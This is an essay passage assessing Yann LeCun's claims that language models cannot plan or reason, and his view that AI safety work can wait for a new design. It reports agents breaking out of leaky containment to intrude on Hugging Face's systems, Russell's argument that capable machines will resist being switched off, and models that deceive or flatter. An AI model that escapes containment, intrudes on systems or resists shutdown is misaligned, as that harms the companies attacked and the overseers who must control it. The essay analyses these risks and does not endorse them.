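Disguising the names makes no difference to a classical planner, and it now makes little difference to Gemini. The model wrote much more working on the disguised problems, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. Its working shows that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem. For example, it identified a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid as the game Sokoban. In those cases it might have been drawing on solutions from its training data. But it never recognised the other four kinds, and the number of problems it solved fell by seven in each group.

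Gemini's advantage over the classical planners is small and uneven. In one domain it solved all 45 problems, while the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but in a planetary rover domain it solved only 16 to Scorpion Maidu's 31. The task was to find any plan that works, and classical planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest one. Classical planners also run on a single processor core, while the language models need racks of expensive chips. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models planning on their own were much less consistent across kinds of problems than a system in which the model translated the problem and a classical planner searched for the plan.

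The competition problems have fixed rules and complete information. LeCun's favourite example of planning is a trip from New York to Paris, which starts with getting up from a chair and depends on traffic that nobody can predict. He told Fridman that such a trip requires planning at several levels, from "go to the airport" down to moving a muscle, and that nobody knew how to train a system to find the right levels for itself. The competition problems do not test whether a system can find those levels. But LeCun said that language models certainly can't plan, and the best of them now match purpose-built programs on problems that computer scientists have used for decades to measure planning.

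### The mathematics of 2026

AI systems have done even better in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds in a finite time. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Institute offers a million dollars each. The model used 10,000 AI agents, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*.

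In *AI will not make mathematicians obsolete*, the Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) explained that the system had constructed a smooth outside force that drives a fluid from complete rest to a breakdown. The official wording of the problem allows this as a solution. Klainerman considers that wording a mistake, because mathematicians mainly want to know about a fluid with no outside force acting on it, and on that question, he wrote, "nothing has come close".

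His assessment was out of date within two months. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger result on 20 November. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in a post that month that their proof relied heavily on AI and needs no outside force. People may also have contributed more to OpenAI's result than the announcement suggested. Live Science reported in September that Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, and that OpenAI denies having seen that work.

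On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. Put simply, the hypothesis is that prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they would be if each number x were prime by chance, with probability 1/ln(x). For the primes up to a trillion, the count should differ from that prediction by at most about a million times a slowly growing factor. Equivalently, certain points where a function equals zero all lie on a single line. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved that none of these points is more than 3/8 away from the line. Before that, mathematicians knew only that the distance was less than 1/2.

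The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day a group of independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. Nobody yet understands it as a whole. Aaronson expects mathematicians will need years to extract the ideas and explain them in their own terms.

Alpöge did much of the work by guiding the AI through the proof, though he also wrote that at some point "Claude began to leave me in awe" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that the collaboration took months and believes that current AI could not have found the proof alone. That is plausible, but the 17 million lines are probably more Lean than people have ever written,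 so the model must have supplied nearly all of the individual steps. OpenAI had also released 706 significant results at once in October, according to Williams, and it is hard to credit one gifted collaborator with all of them.

Klainerman said in September that AI is very good at finding "a needle once someone else has built the haystack". He meant that the systems, guided by ideas that people developed, search for a particular example far more thoroughly than a person could. That fits OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, where one example of a breakdown settles the matter. It fits the Riemann hypothesis less well, because the hypothesis makes a claim about infinitely many points and no single example could prove it. People still chose the question and built the library of formal mathematics that the proof draws on.

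In October 2023 LeCun said that language models were "not capable of real reasoning". A system that can produce most of a valid argument that had eluded mathematicians for 167 years is reasoning in any ordinary sense of the word. LeCun partly conceded this in Seoul when he made an exception for mathematics and software. After the Riemann proof, Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving soon. *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that LeCun joked that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. That is a fair answer to Wang, but it is about skill in the physical world and doesn't address whether language models can reason.

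### Work that nobody can check automatically

A better reply is that mathematics is the easiest case. The blogger Jay Kruer, in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, calls it the "absolute best case scenario" for AI agents. A theorem already states exactly what the agent has to achieve. Mathematicians have examined it for decades, and the proof checker Lean can immediately check whether a proof is valid. Even so, bugs in Lean have occasionally caused it to accept false proofs written by language models.

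Most jobs have no such checker, and Kruer argues that building one may take more work than doing the job. He says a typical computer processor project has about three engineers specifying and testing the chip for every one designing it. People can review the output instead, but they are slow, and even experts can miss a plausible mistake.

Marcus similarly argues that Alpöge and Claude depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people built over years, and that biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess. The comparison seems too harsh, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while the general-purpose models that prove theorems also write software and answer questions about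 tax. But his main point, that the success may not carry over to work nobody can check, is harder to dismiss.

LeCun describes search as generating answers and choosing among them, so a system that searches is only as good as the component that chooses. He told Manyika that a program can be run and a proof checked, but that more often "you need a human to say" which answer was good. Having a model write 300 drafts of a report would not help much if it couldn't tell which draft was best.

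Kruer says software companies still hire weak programmers who would score far below the models on standard tests, and he takes this to mean that the models can't yet be left to work alone. He also says that small changes to a familiar task are enough to make them fail or cheat. He gives no figures for either claim, and companies may have other reasons for hiring these programmers. Williams leaves the question open and thinks AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

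Some of the tasks that people worry about are also checkable. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Some parts of AI research, such as choosing which question to study, have no clear test, but it is easy to measure whether a program runs faster or a model scores higher. Breaking into a computer is even easier to check, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. Kruer himself names security research, along with mathematics, as a field where this kind of search has produced headline results. The argument that mathematics is the easiest case is therefore somewhat reassuring about office jobs, but much less so about hacking.

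### "No longer pure LLMs"

LeCun can defend his claim against nearly all of these results. He told Manyika early in 2026 that the systems that reason by search "are no longer pure LLMs". On this view, the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes are not evidence against him, because he only ever said that a language model can't plan by itself. He has a point, since an agent that writes a proof, sends it to Lean and tries again has a checker that the language model lacks, and search through many candidates is roughly what he said was missing.

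Which systems this defence covers depends on what "pure" means. LeCun describes an impure system as one with a separate network that rates the candidates. DeepSeek-R1 has no such network. It writes one long text, a token at a time, and any trying and discarding of candidates happens in that text. Apple's researchers studied such texts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that on moderately hard puzzles the model usually went through several wrong solutions before reaching the right one. On easy puzzles it often found the answer early and then kept exploring wrong ones. This is a search, though a wasteful one, and R1 solved 157 of the 360 competition problems by generating text in the same way. GPT-4.1, which answers without this kind of working, solved 20.

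LeCun could instead call a model pure only if its developers trained it to predict text and did nothing more. Valmeekam and colleagues took roughly this position in 2024, when they described o1 as fundamentally different from earlier language models. The claim that pure language models can't plan then mostly holds, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 did very badly. Even those models had further training, so the definition would need refining. But the claim would then apply only to a kind of system that the leading companies have largely stopped relying on for difficult work.

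In a debate with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, LeCun argued that language models can't truly plan and therefore pose no existential threat at present, according to The Decoder. He said the danger would arise only when systems become autonomous. It's hard to find one meaning of "language models" that makes his premise true and his conclusion relevant. If he means pure language models, the premise may be true, but the conclusion covers only systems that few people are worried about. If he means the reasoning models and agents that companies deploy, the conclusion is relevant, but the premise is false for at least some kinds of planning.

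His best option is to drop the word "can't" and argue about degree. Today's agents search clumsily and use a lot of computation doing it, they have no reliable way to check most kinds of work, and they plan badly in the physical world. Each of these points has some merit, and together they may be enough to make a takeover by present systems very unlikely. But this argument, unlike the one about tokens and layers, depends on how much computation a company or a criminal will pay for and on which harmful tasks have a clear test of success.

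LeCun's own comments on recent incidents don't rely on the models being unable to plan either. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone directing each step. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", he told Forlini, adding that the closed environments meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed" and that such incidents were totally preventable. He may well be right, but that means safety depended on how well those environments were designed, and the agents could plan well enough to escape badly designed ones.

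## Whether weakness today means slow progress

LeCun wrote on a slide for his Harvard talk in March 2024 that "we are nowhere near human-level AI today". His evidence was the learner driver, the child who clears the table and the house cat. These examples show how far behind machines were, but not how fast they were catching up. In the same slides, he predicted that AI assistants will handle all our dealings with the digital world "in the near future" and will need human-level intelligence to do it. If both predictions are right, human-level AI can't be very far off.

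Suppose for the sake of argument that a single scale could measure ability. The time left before AI becomes dangerous would then be

T = (D − A) / r

where A is today's ability, D is the level at which AI becomes dangerous, and r is the yearly progress. The cat comparison is an estimate of A, which gives no date without D and r. LeCun does have a separate reason for thinking that r is small. He believes language models are a dead end, so somebody still has to invent whatever will cover the remaining distance. That belief rests partly on claims about what language models will never do, and some of these are now old enough to check.

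### Predictions of what language models could not do

LeCun made the best-known of these claims on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. He said that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves too. He believed no text in the world explains this, so a machine trained on text, even "your GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 easily reasoned about physical interactions like this one. GPT-4 probably didn't get the answer from people discussing the podcast, because OpenAI said the vast majority of its training data ended in September 2021. GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, but users also got correct answers from the text-only GPT-3.5.

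LeCun may well have been right that hardly anyone writes this fact down. But plenty of stories mention a cup carried on a tray or luggage on a cart, and a model that learns to predict such stories can learn the rule from them. He wrongly assumed that a model learns only what somebody has stated explicitly. His broader point, that models trained mainly on text have a poor grasp of how things move, has held up better, since these models do poorly on video.

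In March 2023 LeCun posted a harder puzzle. Seven gears stand in a ring, each meshing with the gears on either side. If gear 3 turns clockwise, which way does gear 7 turn? None of the gears can turn, because meshed gears turn in opposite directions and a ring with an odd number of gears would need two neighbours to turn the same way. GPT-4 tended to name a direction. In a widely shared exchange, it got the puzzle right after a user added that the question came from Yann LeCun, who doubted the power of AI. That success is weak evidence, since the hint suggests a trick question. But LeCun offered the puzzle as a test of current models and made no prediction about later ones, so GPT-4's failures did not show how its successors would do. The leading reasoning models now solve puzzles of this size without difficulty.

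Gary Marcus published a list of questions that GPT-2 got wrong and took them as proof that predicting text was not enough. One asked how many trophies were on a table if there were two and someone added another. *My Bet*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a test that gave an advanced version of GPT-3 the same questions, plus similar new ones in case OpenAI had patched Marcus's examples by hand. The newer model solved many of them. Marcus published a new list for GPT-3, and GPT-4 answered a sample of those questions correctly, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023).

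A commenter on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* warned that GPT-4's training data might have included the published questions. Marcus also chose questions that a model had just got wrong, and since a model's answers vary, even the same model would get some of them right on a second try. These effects probably explain some of the improvement, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it across two lists in a row.

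Experts have also been wrong about what progress would require. The 2021 paper that introduced MATH, a set of competition math problems, said that much better scores would probably require new algorithms. The best models then scored about 5%, and in August 2021 professional forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. That June, Google's Minerva scored 50%. Minerva was an ordinary language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text, and its answer to each problem was the most common one among many attempts.

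LeCun's forecast about cats is harder to score. In late 2023 he said that society would probably get "cat-level" or "dog-level" AI years before human-level AI, CNBC reported. If abilities are judged one at a time, that order has already failed, because AI has helped to prove new theorems while robots are still learning to work in kitchens. LeCun could reply that human-level AI means a machine that can do everything a person can, which includes most of what a cat can do. His forecast would then be true almost by definition, but it wouldn't help anyone anticipate a machine that is clumsier than a cat and better than people at mathematics.

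LeCun also said in the 2022 podcast that whatever makes human intelligence different "cannot be that complicated", because it appeared within the last million years and involves less than 1% of the genome. He thinks most of the complicated machinery already exists in cats and dogs. If so, building cat-level AI would be most of the work, and human-level AI might follow quite quickly.

### Optimists who were wrong

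People who expected fast progress have made mistakes at least as bad. OODA Loop collects several 2024 forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would arrive. Elon Musk made the boldest, predicting AGI by the end of 2025. The table lists his forecast with some older ones.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
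| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | A machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years | Nothing close by 1978 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists in five years, perhaps ten | Demand for radiologists was still growing in 2025 |
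| Elon Musk, 2019 | Over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AGI by the end of 2025 | AI still fell well short of people at many jobs |

Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, disputed the quotation, which appeared in *Life* magazine. Simon and Newell were right that a computer would win at chess, but it took almost four times as long as they predicted.

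Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Software became good at spotting particular diseases on scans, but radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans to take and deal with unusual cases. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. That year Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

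More recent forecasts have had mixed results. In March 2025 Dario Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and it wasn't. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the main predictions from the essay where Aschenbrenner expected AGI by 2027. By mid-2026 three were on track, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one, that open models would fade, was clearly wrong. One person assigned these grades and asked readers to check them.

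These cases are all famous, so they can't show which side is wrong more often. They do suggest that sceptics tend to be wrong about particular tests and optimists about whole jobs. For catastrophic risk, a lot therefore depends on whether a given harm is more like a test or a job. Breaking into a computer is more like passing a test, while running a country's power stations without people is more like doing many whole jobs.

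### Driverless cars

Driverless cars offer some support to both sides. In January 2022 LeCun said "we don't have self driving cars" because the usual training methods need far too many examples or attempts. He said a system without a model of the world would have to drive off a cliff thousands of times before it learned that this was a bad idea, while a teenager can foresee the result without trying it.

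Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, began carrying paying passengers in Phoenix without a driver in 2020. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Driverless taxis are now an ordinary business in some cities, though they operate only in areas that their makers have mapped and tested. They arrived many years later than optimists promised, and nobody has built a car that can learn to drive in 20 hours. LeCun's joke in late 2026 about a superintelligence that still can't drive was fair if he meant a general-purpose model that learns to drive as a person does, but it was out of date as a description of what machines can do on the road.

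In the same podcast, LeCun discussed Tesla's approach to teaching cars to drive, which breaks driving into a hundred or more separate tasks and collects new data whenever cars get into trouble. He regards this as a shortcut, but said there was nothing wrong with it and that "that's called engineering". He also described how speech recognition and translation began with many hand-built components, which learning gradually replaced. An ability can therefore arrive years before anyone finds an elegant way to produce it, if someone will fund the laborious engineering.

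### What LeCun got right

LeCun has also won some large bets. As Dina (2026) notes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, he built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s. For two decades most researchers preferred other methods for recognising images. LeCun told Fridman that even in the mid-2000s those methods worked better, because the sets of training images were too small for his method. Larger sets and faster chips then made convolutional networks the standard.

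He also saw early how most training would work. For years he has compared machine intelligence to a cake whose bulk is self-supervised learning, in which a system learns by predicting missing parts of its data. In the podcast, he argues that this method gives the system more feedback than the alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the system occasionally receives a single number showing how well it did. When a person labels an image with one of 1,000 categories, the label provides just under 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000). When a system predicts the next part of a video, it can compare its guess with an entire clip.

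Language models, which learn by predicting the next token, are the most successful example of self-supervised learning so far. But LeCun underestimated what reinforcement learning could add. In 2022 he expected it to become "either obsolete or useless or easy" once self-supervised learning worked properly. Reinforcement learning has since turned ordinary language models into reasoning models, though "easy" was a reasonable guess, since DeepSeek did this without a new architecture.

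LeCun's caution about dates has held up too. In 2024, when Musk was promising AGI by the end of 2025, LeCun told an audience in London that even human-level AI was a distant prospect. Musk's deadline passed without AGI. LeCun has been a good judge of which ideas would eventually work and how long a complete, human-like machine would take, but less reliable about what language models would learn to do in the meantime.

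### Measured rates of progress

Direct measurements of the rate of progress are now available, and old forecasts are only a rough guide to it. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decided whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

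In October 2025, agents failed almost completely, with odds of success of 1 to 39. A year later the odds were about 1 to 1.4, a 27-fold improvement. If the odds kept improving at that pace, the score would pass 90% in about ten months. If the score instead rose by the same number of points each month, it would take about 16 months. Both estimates may be too short, because the remaining projects may be much harder than the ones agents can already do, and two measurements are weak evidence of a trend. But they show that a very low score can be followed by a high one within about a year.

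The research group Epoch AI combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, each test has a difficulty B, and the model's expected score on the test is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − B)))

where s shows how steeply scores on that test rise with capability. A model for which C equals B should score 50%. Fitting the formula to all known scores at once puts old and new models on one scale, even if they have no tests in common.

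Epoch estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. On 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. The time horizons METR measures also grew quickly up to 2025. These results don't suggest that the technology is nearing its limits, though a steady trend can end with little warning.

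A point on the index has no natural meaning, and nobody has worked out where a cat or a system able to cause a catastrophe would score on it. The index can be used to estimate r in the first formula, but not D.

Neither index measures physical skill, which is the largest omission and the area where the comparison with a cat fits best. A model could gain 14 points a year for a decade without getting any better at jumping onto a wall. The recent robot results don't show how fast physical skill is improving, because a single success rate from a factory or a simulator can't measure change over time. The indices also don't measure how much training a system needed, which is what LeCun cares about most. The freelance projects exclude work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring.

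The capabilities index is only a rough guide even to office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch tested recent models on tasks from its staff's work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on the index. All six models tested fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees on every task. LeCun can therefore accept the measured rates and still say that human-level AI is a long way off, but slow progress in robotics doesn't show that progress in software is slow too.

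### If AI needs a new architecture

LeCun may still be right that human-level AI needs a different design. His Paris-based company, AMI Labs, is looking for one and raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, reportedly the largest first funding round for any European start-up. In early June the company had about a dozen staff, no product and a research agenda spanning years, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

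In March 2024 LeCun told Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. In April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that "at the very best" researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. He added that in 70 years of AI research the problem had always turned out harder than people thought.

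That puts the good path in 2031 at the earliest. LeCun did not say how long the rest would take, but his own career gives some idea. Convolutional networks took more than 20 years to be widely adopted. Once neural networks clearly worked, though, they spread quickly. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun recalls that nearly every speech recognition system on mobile phones was using a neural network within 18 months of the first papers to show an improvement. Convolutional networks for images spread within months in 2013.

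The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is another precedent. Google researchers published it in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If a successor proved itself in 2031 and took as long to mature, its equivalent of ChatGPT would appear in 2036. It could easily take longer, since most new designs fail and this one has to learn from video, which LeCun's colleagues had already worked on for about ten years with little success. It could also be quicker, because the transformer's developers had to build up their computing power as they went, while a successor could use existing data centres. LeCun believes that YouTube probably contains enough data to learn how to be a cat. If he is right, the missing part is a method, and we can't predict when someone will find it from how badly current methods work.

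A delay of ten years, or even 30, would apply only to abilities that language models can't reach. LeCun argues that these models will stop short of human-level intelligence, but they could still become much better at writing software, finding security flaws or deceiving people. He also said at Brown that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that letting systems with this weakness act "might be dangerous".

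### Whether AI could speed up the search

Today's models may also shorten the delay by helping researchers to find their successor. How much they help depends on which parts of the research they can do. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If half the work of research is programming and AI does it ten times faster, five years of research would take two years and nine months. If programming is only a fifth of the work, the same improvement would save less than a year. Researchers spend the rest of their time having ideas, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean.

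AI has so far increased programming much more than finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan describes in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. In Epoch's test of real work, the models also showed almost the opposite of the habits needed to search for a new architecture. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

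AI agents do better when a research problem has a clear score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable faults in small models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Parts of LeCun's programme also have clear scores. For example, Balestriero and LeCun measured how many training samples a network needs to reach a given level of agreement with a vision model, and agents could test thousands of variations on that experiment. People would still have to decide whether the score measured anything important.

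A modest speed-up therefore seems likely, but a very large one would require models to get better at choosing what to study. At Brown, LeCun said AI had huge potential to speed up materials science and other basic research. There is no obvious reason AI research should benefit less, especially since its experiments already run on computers.

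## Whether safety work can wait until a design exists

Even if human-level AI is decades away, work on its dangers may not be able to wait, because some preparations take decades too. Besides the long timeline, LeCun favors waiting because he thinks that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it works, that weaker systems will give people time to learn, and that engineers can build later systems to obey.

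### Jet engines and Mars

LeCun's best-known comparison is with regulating jet airlines in 1925, before jet airliners existed. It comes from a Financial Times interview that Today in the Markets reposted. He tells much the same story about turbojet engines, set in 1920 in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* and in 1930 in 21st Century Chronicle's report. In the 1920 version, he says that until there is a "semi credible design", people are "discussing the sex of angels", a proverbial pointless debate.

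Yann LeCun told Lex Fridman in 2024 that nobody had discovered a general principle for making turbojets safe. Engineers refined them for decades, and because a better engine is also more reliable, safety was part of ordinary design work. He expects AI to become safe the same way, without "specific provisions" for safety, according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*.

The history of aviation supports him on engineering more than on regulation. In 1926, a year after the date in his example, the US Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which had the government license pilots and inspect aircraft. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in the air. Government investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and manufacturers changed their designs. Nobody could have written a rule against that fault in 1926, but by the time of the crashes governments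 had been inspecting aircraft and investigating accidents for decades.

The comparison with jets also treats today's models as if they had not been invented yet, when many millions of people were using them by 2023. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us* complained that LeCun was overlooking harms they already caused, such as biased output and disinformation. The comparison also assumes that people will survive their mistakes. LeCun says that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but won't wipe out humanity. After a plane crash, engineers can study the wreckage and fix the next plane. His critics doubt that anyone could do that after the worst AI accidents, and the history of jets can't settle whether they are right.

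Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, compared the problem to overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be serious in hundreds of years, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now" (Jezebel, *The case against killer robots*). He added that nobody had even landed on the planet (*Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*). At a conference in March 2016, he said he didn't object to other people setting up committees on killer robots, but he didn't want to be on one (Fortune, 2016).

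In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell replied that nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments were pouring resources into more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

Ng also said the danger was so far away that he didn't know how to work on it productively. This practical reason was harder to answer, and it was reasonable in 2015. But researchers now have models that deceive and flatter people, and they can measure whether a change in training reduces those faults. LeCun can still object that they are studying the wrong kind of machine.

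### How long the preparation takes

Russell argues that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he says, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence. He has also imagined a superior alien civilisation emailing humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sending back an out-of-office reply.

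The danger in both examples is more definite than the danger from AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, and they would know roughly what they had to deflect. The asteroid and the aliens would also be on their way whatever people did, whereas people could choose not to build human-level AI. But Russell only needs to show that a distant date is not enough to justify waiting.

Suppose it takes 15 years of work to make powerful AI safe, and there is a 20% chance that such AI will arrive within ten years. If the chance is the same every year, the probability that it arrives within t years is

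1 − 0.8^(t / 10)

Work that starts now will finish in year 15, with a 28% chance that the AI arrives first. Work that starts in ten years will finish in year 25, and that chance rises to 43%. Waiting ten years therefore lowers the chance of being ready in time by 15 percentage points. Even if work starts now, it will be at least five years from finished if the AI arrives within ten years.

LeCun, however, wants to wait for a design rather than a fixed number of years, so it hardly matters how far off the AI is. If the next design led to a powerful system in five years, as the transformer did, and safety work that began with the design took 15 years, that work would finish ten years late, whether the design came in 2031 or 2131. The system's makers would have to hold it back for ten years or release it before it was safe.

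LeCun could answer that starting early is pointless if the early work is useless. Suppose the design appears in 15 years and the system in 20, and that the safety work takes 15 years once the design exists. If a year of work without the design achieves a third as much as a year with it, starting now leaves the work five years short instead of ten. If it achieves nothing, starting now doesn't help. The 15 years of safety work is an invented figure, but LeCun can't easily insist on a much shorter one, since he says it took decades to make turbojets reliable.

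### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun has done some of this early work himself, by proposing how to control machines that don't exist yet. He agrees with his critics that language models are not controllable. Developers shape the models' behavior by training them on examples of good answers, but people can ask far more questions than the examples can cover. He told Fridman that someone can always find a prompt unlike the examples, and that the model will then produce nonsense. *AMI not AGI?* reports that in Paris he called for systems that are safe "by design not by fine-tuning".

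In his "objective-driven" AI, a world model would predict the result of each action the system might take. The system would then choose the action with the lowest total cost:

total cost = cost of falling short of the goal + cost of breaking guardrails

One guardrail might be to obey people, and another might be not to obey them if that would hurt others, "within limits". The system would check every action against the guardrails before taking it, even in situations its training had not covered. If this worked, it would be a real advance on fine-tuning, which only makes bad behaviour less likely.

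The designers would have to decide how much each guardrail counts. If breaking a guardrail only counts against a plan, a big enough gain on the task can outweigh it. If the guardrail is an absolute limit, the system may refuse to do almost anything, because even driving to the shops carries some risk of hurting someone. The check also covers only the harm that the world model predicts. LeCun's architecture is designed to ignore details it can't predict, and some of those may matter a great deal to people. He told Fridman that any planning system can go wrong in two ways: its objective may not match what people really want, or its model of the world may be inaccurate.

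Russell thinks the mistake is giving a machine a fixed objective at all. People can't write down everything they care about, and nothing in the objective makes the machine protect what they leave out. He quotes LeCun as saying that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that a capable machine will resist being switched off, whatever its objective, because it can't achieve that objective once it is off.

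LeCun would rely on the obedience guardrail to prevent this, so the disagreement is largely about whether anyone can define obedience well enough for a system that is smarter than its designers. He expects no "silver bullet" and no mathematical proof of safety. He says engineers will get some guardrails wrong, notice when a system does something unexpected, and fix the guardrails. Most engineering works this way, but it requires that people survive the mistakes and that the system let them make the fix.

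He has also said that developers could give AI systems a "moral character", much as laws govern what people do. The Decoder likens this to the constitution Anthropic wrote for its chatbot Claude. A commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* objects that people often break laws and that many governments have awful laws. Laws also depend on police and courts that are stronger than nearly everyone who breaks them, and it is not obvious who would enforce rules on machines more capable than people.

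Safety work doesn't have to wait for human-level AI. V-JEPA 2 already chooses a robot arm's movements by predicting their effects. Researchers could add a penalty for moving close to a person's hand and measure how often the arm does so anyway. The findings might not apply to a much more capable system, but they would show whether LeCun's approach works at all.

### Warnings from weaker systems

LeCun told Fridman that the arrival of human-level AI is "not going to be an event". He said people will first build systems about as intelligent as a cat or a parrot, then improve them gradually and learn at each stage how to keep them under control. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly wrote that there will be "really grumpy machines" long before any machine wants to fight people, and "quite annoying" machines before the grumpy ones. Schneier, who quotes Brooks, also expects to see new security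 risks coming long before they arrive.

Progress since 2022 has been fast but not sudden, and researchers have found faults to study in each generation of models. LeCun and Brooks have been right to that extent. But the abilities haven't arrived in the order LeCun expected, and anyone waiting for a machine as capable as a cat would have missed several warnings about software.

People also have to act on a warning. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell reports that the unnamed head of an AI company thinks a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl is "the best we can hope for", because governments won't regulate AI without one. This person also believes that any company boss who tried to slow down would lose their job. This is one person's opinion, reported second-hand, but companies do face competitive pressure.

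Russell points out that from 1991 to 2010 the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity a year as it had just before Chernobyl. So a disaster can produce a strong reaction, but the reaction comes after people have died and may deprive others of much of the technology's benefit. Smaller incidents are easier to explain away. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, LeCun blamed badly built test environments. He may be right about that case, but most accidents have a local cause, and people who look no further will rarely treat an accident as a warning.

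Yoshua Bengio, LeCun's fellow Turing Award winner, worries that AI could advance suddenly, with little warning. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he describes someone finding a better algorithm and running it on the huge data sets and computing power that already exist. LeCun thinks nobody could get far ahead this way because ideas spread too quickly. He told Fridman that others reproduced AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, within three months. He also told Manyika that the idea of ten people solving the problem in secret was "complete BS".

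LeCun argues that if several groups have similar systems, the well-behaved ones can restrain the others: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". Bengio agrees that AI could help with defence, but he points out that the defenders would first need systems they could trust, so the safety work has to be done before AI can be used this way.

### Rutherford and Szilard

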